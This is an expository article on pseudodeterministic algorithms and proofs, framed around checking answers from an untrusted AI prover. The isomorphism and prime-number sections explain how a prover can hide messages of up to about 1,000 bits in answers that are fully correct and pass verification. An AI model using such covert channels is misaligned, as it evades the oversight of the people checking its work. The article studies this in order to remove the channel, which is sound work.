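# Pseudodeterministic algorithms and proofs: getting one canonical answer, and what that takes away from an untrusted AI prover

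## Questions with many right answers, and who picks among them

A pseudodeterministic algorithm is a randomized algorithm that returns the same answer on almost every run, even when the question has many correct answers. The term comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory, randomness or outside help a problem takes to solve. A pseudodeterministic proof applies the same idea to an exchange between a powerful party that supplies an answer and a weak one that checks it. The weak party ends the exchange with either the one answer determined by the question alone or no answer. Even if the powerful party cheats, it has only a small chance of making the weak one accept anything else.

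Both notions matter only for questions with several right answers, which are common. A school can usually draw up its timetable in thousands of ways without putting a teacher in two rooms at once. More than 10^97 prime numbers have exactly a hundred digits, and any of them would do for someone who asked for one. Coin flips inside a program may determine which answer comes back, or the party that answers may choose it. The asker may have little reason to trust that party, as with an AI system that solves problems its users cannot solve themselves.

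### Search problems and randomized algorithms

Complexity theorists call a task of this kind a search problem and define it as a relation. A relation R is a set of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is a valid answer to it; R(x) is the set of all valid answers to x. Unlike a function, which gives each input exactly one output, a relation can give an input any number of valid answers, including none. *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) calls a search problem total if every input has a valid answer. Otherwise it is a promise problem, and an algorithm has to find answers only for the inputs that have them.

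An algorithm counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10^30, too many for any computer.

A randomized algorithm flips coins, so its output can differ between runs on the same input. Its error probability is the chance, over the coin flips, that the output is wrong, and the usual definitions require it to be at most 1/3 on every input. The 1/3 is a convention, because repeating the algorithm makes errors less likely. On a yes-or-no question, taking the majority answer of a hundred runs brings the error probability below one in a thousand.

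Majority voting can fail on search problems, because a hundred runs may return a hundred different correct answers. Goldreich (2025), in *Multi-pseudodeterministic algorithms*, treats this as a deficiency separate from the need for random bits and the risk of error, since in many natural algorithms two runs on the same input agree with only exponentially small probability. Where valid answers are easy to recognise, a user can run the algorithm until an answer passes a check, but two users who do this may still get different answers.

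A pseudodeterministic algorithm repairs this. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (2012), in *On the possibilities and limitations of pseudodeterministic algorithms*, define it through a function s that picks one valid answer s(x) for every input x that has any. This s(x) is the canonical answer, and the algorithm A has to return it with high probability:

Pr[A(x) = s(x)] ≥ 2/3.

The probability is over A's coin flips. Since one answer now has a majority, voting works again: running A repeatedly and taking the majority answer pushes 2/3 as close to 1 as desired. Two people who run A with different coins then get the same result, apart from rare failures. For a question with a single valid answer, the condition adds nothing, since any reliable randomized algorithm already meets it. Santhanam notes in *Pseudodeterminism for Queries and Communication* that pseudodeterminism is a property of the algorithm,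 not of the problem. Two pseudodeterministic algorithms for the same task may settle on different canonical answers, so people who want to agree on an answer must also agree on the algorithm.

### Certificates, provers and verifiers

Many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. One example is finding an isomorphism between two graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some pairs of them. An isomorphism renames the vertices of the first graph so that its edges become exactly the edges of the second. Finding one may take a long time, but checking a proposed one only requires going through the edges.

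NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short string that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. In coNP, every "no" answer has one. The question "do these two graphs differ under every renaming?" is in coNP, because a single isomorphism shows that the answer is "no". When the answer is "yes", it is far less obvious what evidence anyone could send, because the claim covers every renaming. Evidence that no valid answer with some stated property exists is called a proof of nonexistence, and canonical answers often require one.

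Certificates make it possible to split the work between a prover and a verifier. The untrusted prover does the hard computation and sends a result, which the verifier checks using only polynomial time and some random bits. If a check fails, the verifier rejects by outputting ⊥ and has no answer. In an interactive proof the two exchange several messages, and the verifier can ask questions that depend on its random bits, which introduces a small chance of error. For a search problem, an ordinary interactive proof guarantees that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a valid answer, and that a dishonest prover can get it to accept an invalid one only with small probability. Neither guarantee restricts which valid answer the prover sends.

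### Two squares and eight correct answers

A small example shows how much room that leaves. Let both graphs have the vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first has edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1, so it is a square with its corners numbered in order. The second has edges 1–3, 3–2, 2–4 and 4–1, so it is a square with its corners in the order 1, 3, 2, 4.

One can write an isomorphism as four digits, the new names of vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order. The string 1324 leaves vertex 1 alone, swaps the names 2 and 3, and leaves vertex 4 alone. It sends the first graph's edge 1–2 to 1–3, which the second graph contains, and the other three edges pass in the same way. Of the 24 possible renamings, exactly eight pass:

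1324, 1423, 2314, 2413, 3142, 3241, 4132, 4231.

There are eight isomorphisms because vertex 1 can go to any of the four corners of the second square, and the walk can then proceed in either direction. The symmetries of the square give the same count. A square has four rotations (counting the one that moves nothing) and four reflections, and following one isomorphism with each symmetry in turn produces all the isomorphisms. Goldwasser and colleagues use the general fact that the isomorphisms between two isomorphic graphs correspond one to one with the symmetries of either graph.

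Now let a prover supply the isomorphism and a verifier check it. All eight strings pass, so the prover decides which one the verifier ends up with. Since 8 = 2³, this is a choice worth log₂(8) = 3 bits. The unit has a literal meaning. Suppose the prover and some later reader of the output have agreed to number the eight strings from 000 to 111. The prover can then send that reader any three-bit message inside an answer that is entirely correct. (Sending nonsense and forcing a rejection is a ninth option, and no check on the answer can remove it.)

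Counted this way, the prover's freedom of choice is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes it can bring about. Goldreich makes the same conversion for algorithms without a prover. If ℓ bits are enough to record which answer a run settled on, so that a second run can reproduce it, then the algorithm has at most 2^ℓ answers for that input, and one canonical answer corresponds to ℓ = 0.

The prover's choice grows quickly beyond three bits in larger graphs. Suppose each graph consists of ten separate squares, forty vertices in all. The prover can match the ten squares of one graph with the ten of the other in 10! ways and choose one of eight isomorphisms for each pair. That makes 8^10 × 10! valid answers, or nearly 52 bits, which is enough to encode any string of eleven letters. A stricter correctness check would not help, because the plain one already excludes every wrong answer and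 the prover is choosing among the right ones.

### Finding the answer and proving that it is the one

A rule fixed in advance removes the choice by assigning one answer to each input. The usual rule is to take the first answer in lexicographic (dictionary) order. The eight strings above are listed in that order, so the rule gives 1324. Any other rule works too, as long as its answer depends only on the input.

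Goldwasser and colleagues separate two ways to use such a rule. A pseudodeterministic algorithm has to find the canonical answer without help. In a pseudodeterministic proof, a prover supplies an answer and has to prove to the verifier that it is the canonical one. For many problems the verifier needs a powerful prover's help, but the prover is also a second source of variation, so the output has to stay the same whatever the random bits are and whatever the prover does.

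If only one random string in 2^100 would lead an algorithm to a second answer, in practice nobody will ever see that answer. But a prover with unlimited computing power can search for the one message in 2^100 that would mislead the verifier, and send it. The guarantee for a proof therefore has to hold for every possible prover strategy, while an algorithm's guarantee only has to hold for most coin flips. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition requires that, whatever the prover does, the verifier outputs the canonical answer s(x) or rejects, except with small probability.

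Simple remedies fail for this reason. Asking the prover twice and comparing the replies does not help. Agreement between two runs of a randomized algorithm is some evidence of a stable answer, but a prover can send 2413 both times to make the verifier accept it. Asking for the complete list of isomorphisms and keeping the first in dictionary order also fails, because the prover can leave entries out. If it omits 1324, the verifier moves to 1423, and if it sends only one isomorphism, it can choose any of the eight. Every string on the shortened list passes the check, and the verifier cannot tell that any are missing.

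The verifier lacks evidence that no isomorphism comes before 1324 in dictionary order. With four vertices, it can check this itself. Only two renamings come earlier, 1234 and 1243, and both leave the edge 1–2 in place, but the second graph has no such edge. With forty vertices there are 40! renamings, about 8 × 10^47, which is too many to check one by one. The evidence then has to come from cleverer mathematics or from the untrusted prover.

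For some problems, there is no known efficient way to prove that an answer is the canonical one. In the satisfiability problem, the input is a logical formula over true/false variables, and a valid answer is an assignment of values that makes the formula true. A verifier can quickly check that an assignment is valid, but checking that it is the lexicographically first valid one means ruling out all the earlier assignments, and Goldwasser and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time way to do that. A different rule might pick an answer that is easier to prove canonical, so much of the work on a particular problem goes into finding a rule whose answer the verifier can confirm.

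### Where the idea came from

Gat and Goldwasser began the systematic study of pseudodeterministic algorithms in *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications* (2011). They called them "Bellagio" algorithms, continuing the casino theme of two older families of randomized algorithms, Monte Carlo and Las Vegas. One motive was delegated computation. Someone who gives the same task to several machines may want to check them by comparing their results, but a mismatch doesn't show that a machine is wrong if honest machines can return different correct answers. Another motive was cryptography, where parties in different places need to generate the same public parameters.

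Gat and Goldwasser's first examples came from algebra. One was finding a generator modulo a prime p, a number whose powers run through every non-zero remainder. Both 3 and 5 are generators modulo 7, and large primes have very many. Their algorithm for primes of a special form is efficient and almost always returns the same generator. Nobody knew an efficient deterministic method at the time.

The name "pseudodeterministic" soon replaced the first one. Goldwasser (2012), in *Pseudo-deterministic Algorithms*, explained the name by noting that a polynomial-time observer who can only choose inputs and read outputs cannot tell such an algorithm from a deterministic one. *Faster Pseudo-Deterministic Minimum Cut* (2026), which is about finding the lowest-weight set of links whose removal splits a network in two, mentions dealing with an adversary as a reason to want consistent output. An output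 that varies with the coin flips can leak information about them, which an adversary may use to choose the next input. A canonical output depends only on the input, so it reveals almost nothing about the coin flips.

Pseudodeterminism had precursors. Goldreich and colleagues mention the canonical labelling of graphs, along with work by Lenstra and de Smit that contained pseudodeterministic algorithms without naming them. Santhanam's history also includes 1996 research on single-valued nondeterminism, in which a machine may guess but all its successful guesses must lead to the same output.

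Trinh Huynh and Jakob Nordström arrived at the notion of pseudodeterminism independently in 2012 and used the term "consistent algorithms", according to *Pseudodeterministic Communication Complexity* (Göös, Harms and colleagues, 2026). They worked in proof complexity, which studies how long logical proofs must be and how much memory they need. The problem behind their work involves two players and a formula that no assignment satisfies. Each player knows half of an assignment, and by exchanging messages they must name one clause (one of the conditions that make up the formula) that the assignment breaks. The assignment may break several clauses at once, so the task is a relation and not a function, as Nordström (2013) points out in *On the Virtue of Succinct Proofs*.

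Nordström describes how the players can use a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. The proof fills a blackboard line by line, starting from an empty board, which counts as true, and ending with a contradiction, which is false. The players use binary search to find a step where the board turns from true to false under their joint assignment. Sound deductions cannot cause that change, so the line just written must be a clause of the formula that the assignment violates. The proof and the assignment determine the course of the search, so the players name the same clause every time, barring rare errors. A short proof on a small blackboard therefore gives a consistent protocol that uses little communication. Huynh and Nordström showed that for certain formulas every such protocol needs a lot of communication, and concluded that proofs that those formulas are unsatisfiable cannot both be short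 and use little memory.

In both of these lines of work the parties are honest, and only randomness can make runs disagree. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden added a dishonest prover in 2017. Goldwasser (2018) writes in *Pseudo deterministic algorithms and proofs* that, in this extension, the verifier outputs the same answer on different executions "regardless of the prover strategies".

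## How a randomized algorithm can settle on one answer

Without a prover, only an algorithm's own coin flips can make two runs on the same input give different answers. A pseudodeterministic algorithm still flips coins, usually because nobody knows an equally fast method that doesn't, so its designer has to keep the flips from affecting the answer. Most known constructions either use coins only to settle yes/no questions or break ties until a single best answer remains.

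### The definition in full

The condition Pr[A(x) = s(x)] ≥ 2/3 needs an addition to cover inputs with no valid answer. Goldreich and colleagues reserve the empty string for these inputs. When R(x) is empty, s(x) is the empty string, and A must return it with probability at least 2/3. The definition doesn't require a separate way to compute s, and running A is often the only practical way to find s(x).

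In *Reproducibility and Pseudo-Determinism in Log-Space*, Grossman and Liu (2018) define pseudodeterminism without referring to s. They call an algorithm pseudodeterministic if two independent runs on the same input agree with probability at least 2/3. If the possible outputs have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, two runs agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + …, which is at most the largest of the p's. So if two runs agree with probability at least 2/3, some single output has probability at least 2/3. Conversely, an output with probability 2/3 guarantees only a 4/9 probability of agreement, but taking a majority vote over repeated runs quickly raises that figure.

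### Voting, and where it fails

Suppose each run returns the canonical answer with probability exactly 2/3 and, in the worst case, all the other runs return the same alternative. With 3 runs, the canonical answer fails to get a majority with probability 7/27, or 26%. This probability falls to 12% with 11 runs, 0.7% with 51, and about one in 3,700 with 101. For k runs the error is at most (8/9)^(k/2), so every 39 or so extra runs cut this bound tenfold. A number of runs proportional to log(1/δ) is therefore enough to reach error probability δ. Santhanam notes that even an efficient algorithm with error 0.49 yields another efficient one with error below 2⁻ⁿ.

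Grossman and Liu study algorithms whose memory is much smaller than their output, so the algorithms cannot store whole answers and compare them. Grossman and Liu instead choose the output one bit at a time by majority vote. The algorithm runs many times, counts how often a 1 appears at position i, writes down the more common bit and moves on to position i + 1. The more common bit is correct at every position because most runs produce the whole canonical string.

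Suppose an ordinary randomized search for a hundred-digit prime has the same success rate of 2/3. In a hundred runs, about 67 succeed, almost certainly with 67 different primes. If the 33 failing runs all return the same wrong number, that number gets 33 votes and each prime gets one. Goldwasser writes that differing outputs make "correctness amplification impossible for search algorithms". That is a little too strong for problems whose answers are easy to check, because the search can be repeated until an answer passes, and five runs in a row all fail only once in 243 times.

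Without a way to check answers, retrying does not help. Goldreich and Tell (2025), in *Complexity theoretic implications of pseudodeterministic algorithms for PPT-search problems*, construct a problem in which every input has exactly two valid answers among 1, 2 and 3, so a blind guess is right with probability 2/3. They assign some inputs to each randomized program. If the program returns one of the three numbers with probability at least 2/3 on such an input, they make that number the invalid one. Every program that settles on one answer for each input therefore gives a wrong answer on at least one input, while a blind guess is still right with probability 2/3. The problem is artificial, but it shows that a decent success rate alone does not produce a canonical answer.

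### A non-zero point, one variable at a time

Gat and Goldwasser also showed how to find a canonical answer to a problem about polynomials, which are expressions built from variables and numbers by adding, subtracting and multiplying. Given a polynomial f, the task is to find values for its variables at which f is not zero. Such values exist unless f is the zero polynomial, whose terms all cancel when it is multiplied out. Multiplying out can take far too long. For example, the product (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)…(x₅₀ + y₅₀) has 2^50 terms when multiplied out, about a million billion, although computing its value at one point takes only 99 additions and multiplications.

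Random points make the question easy. Let d be the degree of f, meaning the largest number of variables multiplied together in one term, counting repeats. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma concerns what happens when each variable gets a random value from a finite set T. If f is not the zero polynomial, then

Pr[f = 0 at the random point] ≤ d/|T|,

where |T| is the number of values in T. This gives a yes/no test: evaluate f at several random points, and answer "non-zero" if any of the values differs from zero. The test never errs on the zero polynomial, and every additional point makes it less likely to miss a non-zero one.

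A random point at which f is non-zero is already a valid answer, but the next run will find a different one. Gat and Goldwasser therefore discard the random points, keep only the test's yes or no, and use it to find the lexicographically first answer:

1. Give the first variable the smallest value in T and test whether the polynomial in the remaining variables is still non-zero.
2. If it is, keep the value. If not, try the next value in T.
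3. Repeat this for the next variable, with the earlier values in place, until every variable has one.

The procedure cannot get stuck if T has more than d values, because at most d values of one variable can turn a non-zero polynomial of degree d into the zero polynomial.

The polynomial f(x, y, z) = xz − yz is non-zero at 810 of the 1,000 points with coordinates in T = {0, 1, …, 9}, so a plain random search could return any of 810 answers. The step-by-step method first tries x = 0, which leaves the non-zero polynomial −yz, so it keeps x = 0. Next, y = 0 leaves the zero polynomial, so the algorithm moves on to y = 1, which leaves −z. Finally, z = 0 gives 0 and z = 1 gives −1. The answer is (0, 1, 1) on every run in which the tests are right.

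But the tests can be wrong. The polynomial −yz is zero whenever y or z is 0, which is true of 19 of the 100 pairs, close to the lemma's bound of 2/10. If the test used a single random point and hit one of those 19, the algorithm would wrongly reject x = 0 and finish at (1, 0, 1). That answer is valid, since f equals 1 there, but it is not the canonical one. With ten random points per test, the chance of this mistake is 0.19^10, or about 6 in 100 million.

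Santhanam bounds the error for n variables that can each take q values. The method runs at most qn tests. If each test errs with probability below 1/(qn²), the chance that any of them fails is below 1/n, so the algorithm returns the lexicographically first point with probability at least 1 − 1/n.

As of 2024, no efficient deterministic method was known for deciding whether a polynomial is zero. *Constant-Depth Arithmetic Circuits for Linear Algebra Problems* (2024) calls this problem the central example of its kind in the study of arithmetic computation. Progress has been slow even for polynomials of fixed degree. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (November 2026) gives a deterministic algorithm for t variables and constant degree d that is faster than the naive one by a factor of t, but its running time still grows like t^(d−1).

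### Yes/no questions are enough

The polynomial method works because a yes/no question has only one right answer, so majority voting applies to it. Gat and Goldwasser proved that every efficient pseudodeterministic algorithm is equivalent to one of this form, and Goldreich and colleagues took the theorem as their starting point. To state it one needs the class BPP, which contains the yes/no questions that some polynomial-time randomized algorithm answers with error probability at most 1/3 on every input. The theorem is this:

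*A search problem has a polynomial-time pseudodeterministic algorithm exactly when a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can solve it with access to correct answers to some problem in BPP.*

Suppose first that such a deterministic algorithm exists and makes 1,000 calls to the BPP problem. We can replace each call with the majority vote of 101 runs of the randomized test. Each vote is wrong with probability at most about 1/3,700, so the chance that any of the 1,000 is wrong is below 1/3. If every vote is right, the algorithm takes the same steps as it would with the original calls and returns the same answer. That answer depends only on the input, so it is canonical.

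For the other direction, suppose that A is a pseudodeterministic algorithm. Consider the problem of deciding whether bit i of A's output on x equals b with probability at least 2/3. This probability is at least 2/3 if b is the i-th bit of s(x) and at most 1/3 otherwise, so the problem is in BPP. A deterministic algorithm with a BPP oracle can therefore find s(x) one bit at a time.

The outer algorithm has to be deterministic. Gat and Goldwasser point out that if it could flip coins, the theorem would be trivial, because any randomized search algorithm would qualify without making any useful queries.

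### Do these algorithms beat deterministic ones?

P is the class of yes/no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer without randomness. If P = BPP, a deterministic subroutine can replace every randomized test in the construction above, so by the theorem, every problem with an efficient pseudodeterministic algorithm also has an efficient deterministic one. Goldreich and colleagues also proved the converse. If P ≠ BPP, some question is in BPP but not in P. It can be treated as a search problem whose only valid answer is the correct "yes" or "no". An efficient randomized algorithm finds that answer reliably, but no efficient deterministic algorithm can.

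Such an example may seem unfair, since a problem with one valid answer leaves nothing to choose. Goldreich and colleagues address this by padding the answer. A valid answer becomes the correct bit repeated |x| times, followed by any string of |x| bits, where |x| is the input's length. There are then 2^|x| valid answers, and finding one is as hard as before.

Pseudodeterministic algorithms can therefore solve more problems in polynomial time than deterministic ones if and only if P ≠ BPP. Santhanam notes that the field's standard assumptions suggest P = BPP. Under them, any search problem with easily checkable answers and an efficient randomized algorithm also has an efficient deterministic one, which tries the randomized algorithm on a list of pseudorandom strings and returns the first valid answer. If those assumptions hold, pseudodeterminism still offers faster polynomial-time algorithms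 for such problems, and algorithms that are already known where deterministic ones are only expected to exist.

Pseudodeterminism is more restrictive than ordinary randomized search. Santhanam gives a short version of an example by Goldreich and colleagues. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Given a number n, the task is to output a string of n bits whose complexity is at least n − 3. A random string succeeds with probability at least 7/8. But suppose some algorithm returned the same string y with probability above 1/2. A program could then go through all of the algorithm's possible coin flips and print the most common output, which is y. That program needs only about log₂ n bits, plus a constant, to specify n and the procedure, so for large n the complexity of y is below n − 3 and y is not a valid answer.

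### One problem that stands for all the checkable ones

Nobody can check answers to the Kolmogorov problem, because no algorithm computes the complexity of a string. Goldreich and colleagues asked whether every search problem with an efficient randomized algorithm and efficiently checkable answers has a pseudodeterministic algorithm, but could not settle this. *A Note on Unconditional Subexponential-Time Pseudo-deterministic Algorithms for BPP Search Problems* (2017) calls this the major open question. It partially answers the question with algorithms that take more than polynomial time and are guaranteed to work for infinitely many input lengths, but not necessarily all.

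A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that outputs 0 or 1. Sampling 10,000 random inputs usually gives an estimate, within one percentage point, of the fraction of all inputs on which the circuit outputs 1, but the estimate varies slightly from run to run. Rounding it to the nearest tenth usually makes the runs agree for most circuits. But if the true fraction is 0.25, some runs round to 0.2 and others to 0.3, so the algorithm doesn't give the single answer that the definition requires. A finer grid has the same problem with circuits whose true fractions are near its rounding boundaries.

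The same trouble appears when an algorithm builds any checkable answer from yes/no tests. Some of these tests are reliable only under the promise that the probability in question is at least 2/3 or at most 1/3, and may go either way in between. Complexity theorists call the class of such problems promise-BPP. A search that reaches an in-between case may take different branches on different runs, and those branches may end at different answers.

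Dixon, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2021), in *Promise Problems Meet Pseudodeterminism*, proved that the circuit problem has an efficient pseudodeterministic algorithm if and only if every problem in promise-BPP extends to one in BPP. Extending a problem means fixing a definite answer for the in-between inputs too, so that a randomized algorithm can still find all the answers reliably. Goldreich and Tell showed that both conditions hold exactly when every search problem whose solutions can be found and checked efficiently has an efficient pseudodeterministic algorithm.

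Half of the proof is short. For a promise problem and an input x, we can build a circuit that takes the coin flips of the randomized test on x as input and outputs the test's verdict. If a pseudodeterministic algorithm can estimate, to within 1/7, the fraction of inputs on which the circuit outputs 1, we can answer "yes" when the estimate exceeds 1/2. When the true fraction is at least 2/3, the estimate is at least 11/21, and when it is at most 1/3, the estimate is at most 10/21, so the answer is right wherever the promise holds. On other inputs the estimate may fall on either side of 1/2, but it is the same number on almost every run, so the answer is still fixed. For the other half, Goldreich and Tell use the fact that a deterministic algorithm can solve any checkable search problem if it is given answers to a promise-BPP problem. If that promise problem extends to a BPP problem, Gat and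 Goldwasser's theorem gives the canonical answer.

A general method of this kind may be hard to find because it would have large consequences. Dixon and colleagues showed that it would imply that randomized algorithms can decide strictly more yes/no questions when they get more time, which was still unproved for BPP when they wrote.

### Turning any answer into the canonical one

Some problems allow more direct methods. One is to use random coins to find any valid answer and then convert it into a fixed one. Gat and Goldwasser find a generator modulo a prime p this way when p = kq + 1, q is prime and k is small. For p = 7, k is 2, q is 3, and the generators are 3 and 5. The algorithm first searches upwards, without coins, for a number whose powers repeat in a cycle of length 3, and finds 2. Next it picks a generator g at random and lists g³ and g⁶, which are 6 and 1 for both generators. The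 smallest number on the list with a cycle of length 2 is therefore always 6. Multiplying 2 by 6 modulo 7 gives 5, the canonical generator, even in runs where the random generator was 3.

This works for generators because the list of candidates is short. Many problems have too many valid answers to list. Finding a prime of a given length is even harder, because there is no obvious way to turn one prime into another specific prime.

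### Breaking ties between minimum cuts

The minimum cut problem shows how an algorithm can select one answer without listing the rest. A cut divides the vertices of a graph into two non-empty groups, and a minimum cut is one where the edges between the groups have the lowest possible total weight. Ties are common. A ring of 100 vertices with equal edge weights has 4,950 minimum cuts, one for each pair of edges.

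In *Faster Pseudo-Deterministic Minimum Cut*, Yotam Kenneth-Mordoch uses a simple rule to choose one minimum cut. The rule fixes a source vertex s and an order on the other vertices, then finds the first vertex v in that order that some minimum cut separates from s. Among the minimum cuts that separate v from s, it chooses the one with the fewest vertices on v's side.

To see that only one cut can satisfy the rule, suppose there were two, with sides S₁ and S₂ of equal size that both contain v and leave out s. The weights of cuts obey the inequality

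cut(S₁) + cut(S₂) ≥ cut(S₁ ∪ S₂) + cut(S₁ ∩ S₂).

Both terms on the left equal the minimum, and neither term on the right can be below it, so all four are equal. The vertices common to S₁ and S₂ therefore form one side of another minimum cut that separates v from s. This side has fewer vertices than S₁ or S₂, which contradicts how they were chosen.

Agarwala and Varma (2025), in *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms for Minimum Cut Problems*, get a similar effect by changing the graph instead of the algorithm. In a graph with n vertices, they multiply every weight by n + 1 and then add 1 to the weight between s and each other vertex, creating an edge where there was none. The new weight of a cut is n + 1 times its old weight plus the number of vertices on the side without s. Since that number is always below n + 1, a heavier cut stays heavier, and tied cuts stay tied only if they have the same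 number of vertices on that side. They remove the remaining ties with a binary search that adds another small set of weights and reruns the minimum-cut algorithm at each step.

Two pseudodeterministic algorithms can return different minimum cuts of the same graph. The square with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1, all of weight 1, has six minimum cuts. Let vertex 1 be the source and keep the others in numerical order. Under Kenneth-Mordoch's rule, vertex 2 comes first, so the algorithm returns the smallest side that contains it, {2}. Under Agarwala and Varma's weights, the cuts that isolate 2, 3 or 4 each weigh 11, and the other three weigh 12 or 13. Their binary search then breaks the tie among the three lightest cuts by selecting the one whose side contains the highest-numbered vertex, {4}.

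They also differ in the resources they use. In the table, m is the number of edges, and O(·) hides constant factors. "Streaming" means reading the edges in sequence with limited memory, and a "cut query" is a request for the weight of one chosen cut.

| | Randomized | Agarwala and Varma | *Faster Pseudo-Deterministic Minimum Cut* | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | O(m log² n) | O(m log³ n log log n) | O(m log² n) | O(m log^c n), c a large constant |
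| Streaming | O(n log n) bits, 2 passes | about n log⁴ n bits, O(log² n) passes | O(n log n) bits, 2 passes | no known method well below n² bits |
| Cut queries | O(n) | O(n) times log factors | O(n) | about n^(5/3) |

Agarwala and Varma's extra factor in running time comes from the roughly log n steps of the binary search and the log log n repetitions that make each step reliable. For a graph with a million vertices, the factor is around 86, ignoring constants. Kenneth-Mordoch avoids it by building the rule into an existing randomized algorithm, so finding the canonical cut takes at most a constant factor longer than finding an arbitrary one. But Agarwala and Varma's approach works with any minimum-cut algorithm and handles weighted graphs in all three settings, while Kenneth-Mordoch's streaming and query results apply only to unweighted graphs.

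Agarwala and Varma took the idea of changing the weights from earlier work on finding matchings in parallel. A perfect matching pairs every worker with a job the worker can do, with no job used twice. Processors working in parallel must all build the same matching, or they will assemble pieces of different ones. Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani's isolation lemma solves this with random weights. If every possible pair gets a random whole number from a modest range, then with high probability exactly one perfect matching has the lowest total, and all the processors can look for that one. But new random weights in the next run can single out a different matching.

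Goldwasser and Grossman replaced these with weights that a pseudodeterministic algorithm computes from the graph, so the lightest matching is the same on almost every run. Their method covers bipartite graphs, where the vertices form two groups, such as workers and jobs. Anari and Vazirani extended it to all graphs. According to Agarwala and Varma, both methods are slower than their randomized counterparts by a polynomial factor. They describe their minimum-cut algorithm as the first of this type to avoid such a slowdown.

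## Constructing the same prime number every time

The main open problem in Gat and Goldwasser's 2011 paper is to find a pseudodeterministic algorithm that, given only a length n, returns an n-bit prime, meaning a prime with exactly n binary digits. They called this "perhaps the most compelling challenge for finding a unique output". Such primes are plentiful, so all the difficulty lies in consistently choosing the same one.

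### A thousand bits of choice

It is easy to find some n-bit prime by testing random n-bit numbers until one passes. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena's 2004 test checks primality in polynomial time without coin flips, and the search ends soon because primes are common. A worked exercise in *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses the prime number theorem to derive that about 2^(n−1)/(n ln 2) primes have exactly n bits. For n = 8 the formula gives 23.1, and the true count is 23, from 131 to 251. Two runs of the random search at that length return the same prime with probability 1/23, and a person who picks the prime has log₂(23), or about 4.5, bits of choice.

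For n = 1,024 the formula gives about 2^1013 primes, roughly one in every 710 numbers of that length. In practice, two runs will never produce the same prime, and whoever picks the prime has about 1,013 bits of freedom. They can write any 1,000-bit message after the leading 1, then try values for the last 23 bits until the number is prime. About 11,800 of the 8.4 million possible endings should work. The result passes every primality test and contains 125 characters of text, which is one reason to worry about who chooses the primes in a cryptographic system.

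### The first prime, and why nobody can guarantee finding it

The obvious canonical answer is the smallest n-bit prime. Primes near 2^1023 are about 710 apart on average, so a search upwards from 2^1023 should end after a few hundred tests, and it needs no randomness. Cramér's conjecture implies that the gaps between n-bit primes never exceed a constant times n². Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes* that the upward search would then take polynomial time at every length.

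The proven bounds are much weaker. The best one that Chen and colleagues cite allows gaps of about 2^(0.525n). Tao (2009), in *(Research thread V) Determinstic way to find primes*, noted that the Riemann hypothesis lowers this to about 2^(n/2). A mathematician working with the AI model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, so the better bound now holds without assumptions, but at n = 1,024 it still allows a search of 2^512 steps. An older algorithm by Odlyzko needs about as many steps and never depended on the hypothesis. Tao, Croot and Helfgott (2012) took it as their starting point in *Deterministic methods to find primes*. The online collaboration Polymath 4 tried to reduce the number of steps but found no unconditional improvement.

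The same gap in knowledge stops the bit-by-bit method that works for non-zero points of polynomials. Random sampling can reliably determine whether some n-bit prime begins with a given string of bits, as long as primes are known to be common among the numbers that begin that way. Current theorems guarantee this only while at least about half of the bits are still free. Beyond that point, sampling cannot distinguish a range with no primes from a range with extremely few. An algorithm can therefore fix about the first 512 bits of a 1,024-bit prime in a canonical way, but whoever picks the rest still has some 500 bits of choice.

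This obstacle does not arise for irreducible polynomials, which are the counterpart of primes because they do not factor into smaller polynomials. *Pseudo-Deterministic Construction of Irreducible Polynomials over Finite Fields* gives a polynomial-time pseudodeterministic algorithm that finds one of any degree d, with coefficients from a finite number system of q elements. Shoup had already reduced this task to factoring polynomials. Fast factoring algorithms use randomness, but a polynomial has only one factorization, so the random choices do not affect the result. Shoup's deterministic algorithm is slower by a factor of √p, where p is the prime on which the number system is built. This factor is about four billion when p is near 2^64. Nobody has found a similar reduction from constructing a prime to an easy problem with one right answer.

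### A first algorithm from two opposite assumptions

Igor Oliveira and Rahul Santhanam made the first general progress in 2017. According to Chen and colleagues, they showed that for every ε > 0, an algorithm running in time 2^(n^ε) returns a canonical n-bit prime for infinitely many lengths n. Ignoring constants, ε = 1/2 and n = 1,024 gives 2^32 steps, about four billion, instead of 2^512.

Their proof is a win-win argument. It gives one algorithm that works if an unproved statement is true and another that works if it is false, so nobody needs to know which is the case. The statement concerns L, a yes/no problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. L is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, so an efficient randomized algorithm for L would give one for every other problem in the class.

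Suppose L has such an algorithm. Finding the smallest n-bit prime takes little memory, because one can test the numbers in order and discard each one after testing it. The search is therefore a PSPACE task, so an efficient randomized algorithm can find the smallest n-bit prime for every n.

Now suppose L has no such algorithm. Trevisan and Vadhan had shown how to convert the hardness of L into a pseudorandom set, a list of at most 2^(n^ε) strings that no efficient test can distinguish from the set of all n-bit strings. Primality can be tested efficiently, and more than one in 2n of all n-bit strings are prime, so a similar share of the list must be prime. An algorithm can then go through the list and output the first prime. However, the hardness of L means only that every efficient algorithm fails on L at infinitely many lengths, so the list is reliable at infinitely many lengths but not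 necessarily at all of them.

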